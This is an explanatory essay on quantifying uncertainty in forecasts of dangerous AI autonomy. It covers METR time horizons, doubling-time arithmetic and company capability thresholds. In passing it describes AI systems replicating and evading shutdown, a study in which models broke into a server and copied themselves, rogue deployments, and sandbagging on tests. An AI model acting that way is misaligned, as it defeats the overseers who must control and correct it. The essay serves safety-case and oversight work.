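# Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts of when AI systems become dangerously autonomous

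## What is being forecast, and the arithmetic behind a date

Dangerous autonomy is the ability of an AI system to carry out, without human help, long chains of action that could lead to catastrophe. AI developers test new models for it, and they can defend releasing a model by showing that the model lacks this ability. Models keep improving, so this defence will eventually stop working. Forecasts of when that will happen differ by years. The simplest forecast needs only three quantities: how capable the best models are now, how capable a dangerously autonomous model would have to be, and how fast models are improving.

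Automated AI research is one example of such autonomy. A company's AI agents propose an experiment, write the code, run it, read the result and choose the next experiment, while people mostly look on. This can go wrong without anyone intending harm, because each better model speeds up work on the next, and new abilities could arrive faster than the staff can test for them. Some of this is already happening. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent months inside the AI company Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the headline estimate as roughly a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators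 found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

An AI that sustains itself outside its developer's control is a different case. It would have to copy itself out of the company's computers, find computing power elsewhere, earn money to keep running, and evade the people trying to shut it down. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that "profitably survive and replicate on the internet" until they have built up large financial resources. It reported that tests strongly suggested no AI system could do this at the time. At least one of the steps has since become feasible. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a study in which some models, when told to, broke into another server and copied themselves onto it. Surviving independently for months would take many more steps, and a failure at any of them could end the attempt.

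### An argument that expires

A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice's formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The version that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI requires the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below some limit, such as 0.1%, throughout a fixed period of use called the deployment window.

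They explain the possible arguments with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference), or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). In an inability argument, the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, whatever its aims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses inability, control and alignment as the three types of safety argument.

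The inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot cause a catastrophe, can stop being true as the model's abilities grow. To make the argument, a developer asks a red team to list the ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause those catastrophes. For self-sustaining AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest a very modest task, opening an account on an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks, to make sure that it is not hiding an ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also show that the model will keep failing for the whole deployment window, even as users find better ways to run it or the developer modifies it. To support this claim, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer either keep testing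 after release or forecast the model's abilities and show a comfortable margin between what it can do and what would be dangerous.

They rate tests of dangerous abilities as strong evidence and easy to carry out, but the argument that a system is unable to cause harm stops applying once systems become very useful. An AI able to do half of all cognitive work could probably also keep itself alive on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that once models cross the dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue that no person or model will use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm, and the stakes will be higher by then. These arguments need research, and control needs working safeguards, so a developer who doesn't anticipate when the inability argument will fail will have nothing to replace it with.

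The warning time can be short. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes a 2026 study in which METR expected rogue deployments, meaning AI agents that run without permission, to become substantially more robust within months. People can also disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, which is met when AI plausibly causes progress to reach roughly double the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In late 2026 the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, read the published report and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

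### Time horizon and doubling time

Many forecasters measure a margin of safety by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. Its shortest task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a skilled person nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the researchers, describes a task of similar length, which is to work out how someone has scrambled part of a neural network and repair it.

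*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the exact definition of the 50% horizon. Let p(t) be the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, averaged over tasks of that length. This chance falls as t grows, and the 50% horizon is the value of t at which it reaches one half. Researchers estimate p(t) by giving people and models the same tasks, mostly in software.

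A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks, which can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A model may therefore be fully reliable at a particular task that is longer than its horizon, which is a concern if that task is dangerous.

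The time horizon measures how demanding a task is by how long it would take a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Running time can also grow for reasons unrelated to ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a job from twenty operations to eighty, and that runs of one benchmark, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) although each decision is simple. METR's definition also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

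The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. More recent figures are shorter, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

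### Two kinds of interval

Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. They resampled the tasks and the models' attempts at them 10,000 times, refitting the line each time to see how much the doubling time varied. The interval accounts for the chance involved in drawing one set of tasks rather than another of the same kind, but not for the possibility that such tasks are a poor guide to dangerous work or that progress will change pace next year.

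A credible interval is a range to which a forecaster assigns a stated probability, taking all sources of error into account. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) contains both a credible interval and a confidence interval. In January 2026 Cotra had forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. That is a 60% credible interval, and it rests on Cotra's judgement of everything that might happen. The same post reports METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that already existed, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The confidence interval is wide because METR's test contained few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart.

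Readers can mistake the first kind of range for the second. Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, and their 80% confidence interval for the date was about two years wide. They warn in the caption that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about realism, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty", so it is too narrow to use as a credible interval.

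### From horizon to date

Call the present horizon of the best models H0, the threshold H*, and the doubling time D, in months. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace, then after t months it stands at H0 × 2^(t/D). Set that equal to H*, take logarithms to base 2, and the wait comes out as:

months to crossing = D × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and D is the number of months each one takes. The ratio H*/H0 is the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues call for, so the formula converts that margin into the time left before H* is reached. If H0 already exceeds H*, the result is negative and the inability argument no longer holds.

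| H*/H0 | Doublings to go | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 months | 70 months |

Suppose D is 4 months. If H0 is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by one doubling, or 4 months. A tenfold error moves it by about 13 months. The same holds for H*, and the shift doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is. Large errors therefore move the date surprisingly little. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end puts the crossing about 5 months later than the 12-hour estimate does, and the high end puts it about 10 months earlier. Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, with the threshold unchanged, adds 8 to 10 months, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons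 four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

An error in D, by contrast, multiplies the whole wait. If D is 7 months instead of 4, every wait in the table grows by three quarters, which adds 3 months in the top row and 30 in the bottom one. A 20% error in D changes the wait as much as a twofold error in H0 when five doublings remain, that is, when the threshold is 32 times the present horizon. Errors in D matter more the further away the threshold is, so a developer near it should worry most about measuring H0 and defining H*.

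D is the easiest of the three to measure, at least for the past. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task really takes people twice as long as the researchers thought, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic plot moves up without changing slope. Such an error cancels out of the formula if the forecaster measured H* the same way, since only the ratio of the horizons matters, but it remains if H* comes from somewhere else, such as a guess about how long a real research project takes.

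The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step, which is only roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour the relation was close to regular, which is reassuring for present models, but we cannot tell from the data whether it stays regular for tasks that take weeks or months. A smaller problem is that the trend uses public release dates. Models exist inside the company before release, so one would cross the threshold there earlier than the formula suggests.

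Five sources of spread feed into the date, and each belongs to a term of the formula:

- Forecasters disagree about which ability amounts to dangerous autonomy, and that disagreement goes into H*.
- Error in measuring present models goes into H0, and it is growing, since abilities are "getting harder to measure", in the words of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.
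- Abilities are uneven, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software in a comparison that METR reports, so the right H0 depends on which skills the dangerous chain of action requires.
- Test tasks are tidier than real work, so a forecaster has to mark H0 down by some uncertain factor before comparing it with a threshold set in the real world.
- Progress may speed up or slow down, for instance because AI takes over more of the research or because computing power grows more slowly, and any such change alters D partway through the wait.

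## Defining the event to be dated

The threshold H* must be defined first, because a forecast date means little until the forecaster has said what event it refers to. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI could take over the coding at a leading AI company, and Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027. On 6 November 2026, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Three days later, Anthropic released the system card (the safety documentation) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the card says that the model does not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff. These statements concern three different events, so all three could be right, though they would conflict badly if they were about the same event.

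Forecasters who agree on the event can still disagree about its date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all forecast the same milestone, but their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th percentiles from April 2030 to October 2070. These are differences of opinion about AI that a better definition would not settle.

### The thresholds now in use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists the levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a year older, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

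The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, has its own series of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the Superhuman AI Researcher falls between them.

| Who | Milestone | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 |
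| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
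| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
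| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

All three companies have a test based on the speed of progress, but they require different speeds. A company progressing at exactly twice its old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold. It might cross Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means, and it would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind also requires the acceleration to have happened already, and OpenAI requires it to have lasted for months, whereas Anthropic can declare its threshold met if it only expects the acceleration.

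Anthropic's acceleration test is the most detailed. Progress must be double both the fastest pace previously sustained over at least three generations of models and the rate Anthropic would now expect without significant help from AI. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Under the policy, doubling the rate means making two years' normal gains in one. For example, if a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year, and uses it three times as efficiently, its annual gain is ninefold. Double that rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

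Other tests leave more to interpretation. "Any team" in Google DeepMind's automation level could mean one team or every team, and AI might automate one team's work long before it automates every team's. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist, even though AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks. The Automated Coder is clearly defined, but its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. No company will dismiss all its engineers as a test, so a judge has to guess what the company would prefer.

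The companies also have less exact thresholds for autonomy outside research. A system crosses Anthropic's if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Google DeepMind's concerns a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation, and a model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model significantly undermines human control. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories and sets no thresholds for them. A phrase like "cannot rule out" makes the crossing date depend on the tests as well as on the model. If strong models begin to pass every available test, the company can no longer rule out the danger, whether or not a dangerous ability has appeared.

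### Two disputed risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that judge its models against these thresholds, and METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both of its 2026 reports. In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and allowed only coarse answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results.

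METR's other objection was to the event itself, because Anthropic considered AI that automates research completely and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before then. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and measurements that would reveal acceleration earlier.

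The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and this time it addressed acceleration directly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rated the risk of the most serious harms as low, though not as low as before. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but considered its models a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

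The private version, which METR read, stated this less confidently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Measurements of research speed are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

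In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. These findings are compatible because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. Research can double in speed while models still cannot replace the researchers, and the main danger of the faster pace is that it brings stronger models sooner.

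By November Anthropic had changed its answer. Zinner traces the change through successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It did not specify which future models, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In the system card released the day before, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements need not conflict, since the system card assessment covers only one model and the prospectus describes the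 pace of the whole company.

Anthropic may therefore have crossed its threshold by mid-July, by early November, or, based on its observations alone, not yet. The first two dates are almost four months apart, which is nearly one doubling at the recent pace. They differ this much even though the judges were assessing past events at one company against a detailed written definition. A forecast of a similar event should include at least that much uncertainty from the definition alone.

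### What vagueness costs in months

When a threshold is a time horizon, the formula D × log2(H*/H0) gives how far a change of definition moves the date. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still required an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder, but then cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Dividing the threshold by 3 removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which brings the date forward by about 6 months if D is 4 months and 11 months if D is 7 months.

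In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement could explain roughly a third of that shift, although the AI Futures Project's full model is more complicated than this formula. Much of the rest comes from faster measured progress, since Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The two medians alone don't show how much of the change came from new evidence about AI and how much from a revised view of what an Automated Coder has to do.

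Ambiguous wording can cause bigger errors than this. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote its acceleration threshold because readers could take it to mean either doubling overall progress in AI abilities or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different because progress also depends on computing power, which improves models directly and which researchers need to run experiments. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

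Lifland and colleagues measure the speed-up from AI by how far it exceeds 1, since a factor of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that this excess doubles every 5 months for coding. Going from a factor of 2 to 4 triples the excess, from 1 to 3, which takes about 8 months. Going from 2 to 9 raises it from 1 to 8, which takes 15 months. If research as a whole speeds up as coding does, the two readings of Anthropic's old wording, twofold and between fourfold and ninefold, were 8 to 15 months apart.

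Cost limits shift the date too. If the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, a model that can do the work but costs five times as much as a person would take about 8 months to match the person's cost. It would meet Anthropic's replacement test at the start of those 8 months and Google DeepMind's automation test near the end.

### Thresholds that no time horizon can express

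Choosing between one year and three assumes that some finite horizon marks the arrival of an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues say is unclear. A model has a finite 80% horizon only if its success rate drops below 80% once tasks become long enough. An AI that handled projects of every length as reliably as good engineers do might never drop below that rate, in which case its horizon would be infinite. Conversely, a model could manage year-long test tasks and still lack something that a company needs from its engineers.

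The horizon never becomes infinite if the doubling time is constant, but it can if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total. If each takes 5% less, they take 80 months. Forecasters strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, and the answer can move the date by years.

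Lifland and colleagues now prefer to use coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their simplest model has the same shape as the horizon formula. If U0 is the present uplift, U* the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and d the doubling time of the excess over 1, then:

months to crossing = d × log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are U0 = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months. The excess of U over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

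The threshold for uplift is much less uncertain than the threshold for horizons, but the present value of uplift is more uncertain than the present horizon. The group's full model uses an uplift threshold of 32 instead of 20, and using 32 here delays the date by less than 4 months. For the present value, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believed those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4. Starting from 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward by 8 months, and starting from 1.04 delays it by 23 months.

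Staff surveys are also the kind of evidence that METR criticised in the February report. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but reply that a steady bias would distort the level of uplift more than its growth. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every 2 months. They lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the last model in the period was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo settles on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think the growth is slower.

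Revenue is the group's other alternative to time horizons. The Q1 update reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after release. Revenue figures are far more accurate than engineers' estimates of their own speed. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, and it doesn't directly show whether a company could do without its engineers. Lifland and colleagues found that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged them. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and used the same model to turn each into a date.

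### Writing a threshold that two judges would apply alike

A forecaster can prevent much of this confusion by settling five points before estimating a date.

1. Choose an observable event. "AI agents completed these forty research projects" is something a judge can check, whereas a company's preference between its engineers and its AI is not. If the event is a change of speed, fix the baseline by date, as OpenAI does with 2024, and say whether an expected change counts or only an observed one.
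2. State the success rate, the length of the tasks and how much human help the AI may have. Include a rule for close calls such as 1.97 against 2. One option is to count the threshold as crossed once the judges think it more likely than not. A threshold meant as a warning needs a lower bar.
3. Set a cost limit as a ratio to human cost, and list what it includes. Failed attempts and the time people spend checking the AI's work can make up much of the total.
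4. Name who decides, what evidence they will see, and by when. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but according to *OpenAI's red line* it names none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Outside review also has to be quick. METR published its verdict on the July models in November, by which time the time horizon could have nearly doubled.
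5. Say whether internal models count. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best public model, and it had no plans to release it. For automated research such models have to count, because the developer can use them to speed up its own work without releasing them. The date should then be the day on which staff first use the model, not the day of its release.

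Under these rules, the crossing date for automated research might be the first day on which AI agents available to a developer's staff, released or not, can complete 80% of a fixed set of the developer's own research projects. Each project took a skilled researcher at least a month. The agents get the same instructions as the researcher and no further help, and their total cost, including failed attempts and checking, is no more than the researcher's. Three outside evaluators with full access decide by majority within 30 days whether the threshold has been met.

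Before using such a definition, the forecaster can test it by giving two people the same evidence about the models of July 2026 and asking each separately whether those models had crossed the threshold. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work, and until it is fixed, the forecast's range should include the gap between the two judges' dates.

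## Measuring present ability and its error

After choosing the threshold H*, the forecaster needs H0, the time horizon of today's best models. The usual source is METR's published horizons, which are very uncertain for recent models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, and several reasonable changes to the analysis would each lower the estimate by about a third.

### From task results to a horizon

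For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems. In one family, for example, each task is to find a formula that fits some data, and the tasks vary in difficulty. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It says it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. About four people attempt a typical task, but Nguyen and Fithian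 report that for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Long tasks are the most likely to lack timings. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer.

Each AI model then attempts every task about six to eight times, with tools and a limit on how much text it may process. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes as follows:

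p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. METR fits h and β for each model to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

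The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and under this curve the odds are (h/t)^β. Setting them equal to 4 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about a tenth of h, which is about 1 hour 10 minutes. For the models that Kwa and colleagues studied in 2025, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 13 months to the wait for this model's tenfold gap.

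METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new task suite. METR samples task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

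These intervals are wide because the curve is shallow. With β at 0.6, the predicted success rate for a model with a 12-hour horizon is 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. A model with twice the horizon would score only about ten percentage points higher on the longest tasks. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite longer than eight hours. If a model has roughly even odds of passing each one, chance typically moves its success rate by about 11 points, which makes a 12-hour horizon hard to distinguish from a 24-hour one.

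### Intervals near the end of the suite

METR's intervals widened as models came close to solving the longest tasks. All the figures below come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1h | 32min to 1h46 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2h01 | 1h14 to 3h21 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3h34 | 1h57 to 8h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5h20 | 2h50 to 12h09 | 2.3 |
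| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16h or more | 8.5h to 55h | about 3.4 |

The lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate, and nearly all the extra width is at the top. A strong model's successes on eight-hour tasks rule out a horizon of one hour, but the suite cannot rule out a horizon of 50 hours, because no task is that long. For the last two models, the upper limit is beyond the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve past the data. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so that model's slightly lower upper limit does not indicate better measurement.

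Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty, but only until models can complete most of them. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) concluded that "There simply isn't enough data for reliable conclusions." That is fair for the exact horizon of one model, but even the lower limit rules out a horizon of a few minutes. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, and it cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

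In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update based on a longer suite, TH2. Newsroom America reports that the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6, or about seven months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

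A forecaster using this round figure of 40 hours as H0 should allow for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 20 to 80 hours. Barry found that the choice of tasks alone often produced an error of that size on the old suite. The human times for the longest tasks would add more error if, as before, most of them are estimates. With a doubling time of 4 months, starting from 20 hours instead of 80 makes the crossing date 8 months later.

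H0 can also be out of date. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks even when it goes smoothly. If the best measured model is three months old and the horizon doubles every four months, the current best model's horizon is probably about 1.7 times higher.

### The shape of the curve

The bootstrap redraws the tasks but fits the same kind of curve every time, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that this kind of curve is wrong. It is wrong at least for very short tasks, where it predicts almost certain success but real models occasionally fail. The fitting procedure penalises each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so a failure at a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% receives ten times the penalty of a failure at one with a predicted rate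 of 50%. These unexpected failures therefore make the whole fitted curve shallower, which tends to push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down.

Barry demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. The gap between the two horizons shrank from tenfold to less than fivefold. Much of the 13 months that an 80% requirement seems to add may therefore come from a few failures on easy tasks.

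Barry then tried other curves. One never predicted more than 99.5% success, others allowed more failures on easy tasks, and some imposed almost no shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To compare them, Barry left out one task family at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. METR's own curve with a single slope β shared by all models predicted them best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. At a doubling time of 4 months, this would move a crossing date about two months later.

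The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% horizon. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) describes it as something of an afterthought, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refits the data with a model that allows for differences between tasks, and puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. Barry's alternatives raise the 80% horizons by at most a factor of two. A forecaster whose threshold requires 80% success should therefore not take H0 directly from the published curve.

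A 99% horizon would suit many safety arguments better, but METR doesn't report one. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the estimate.

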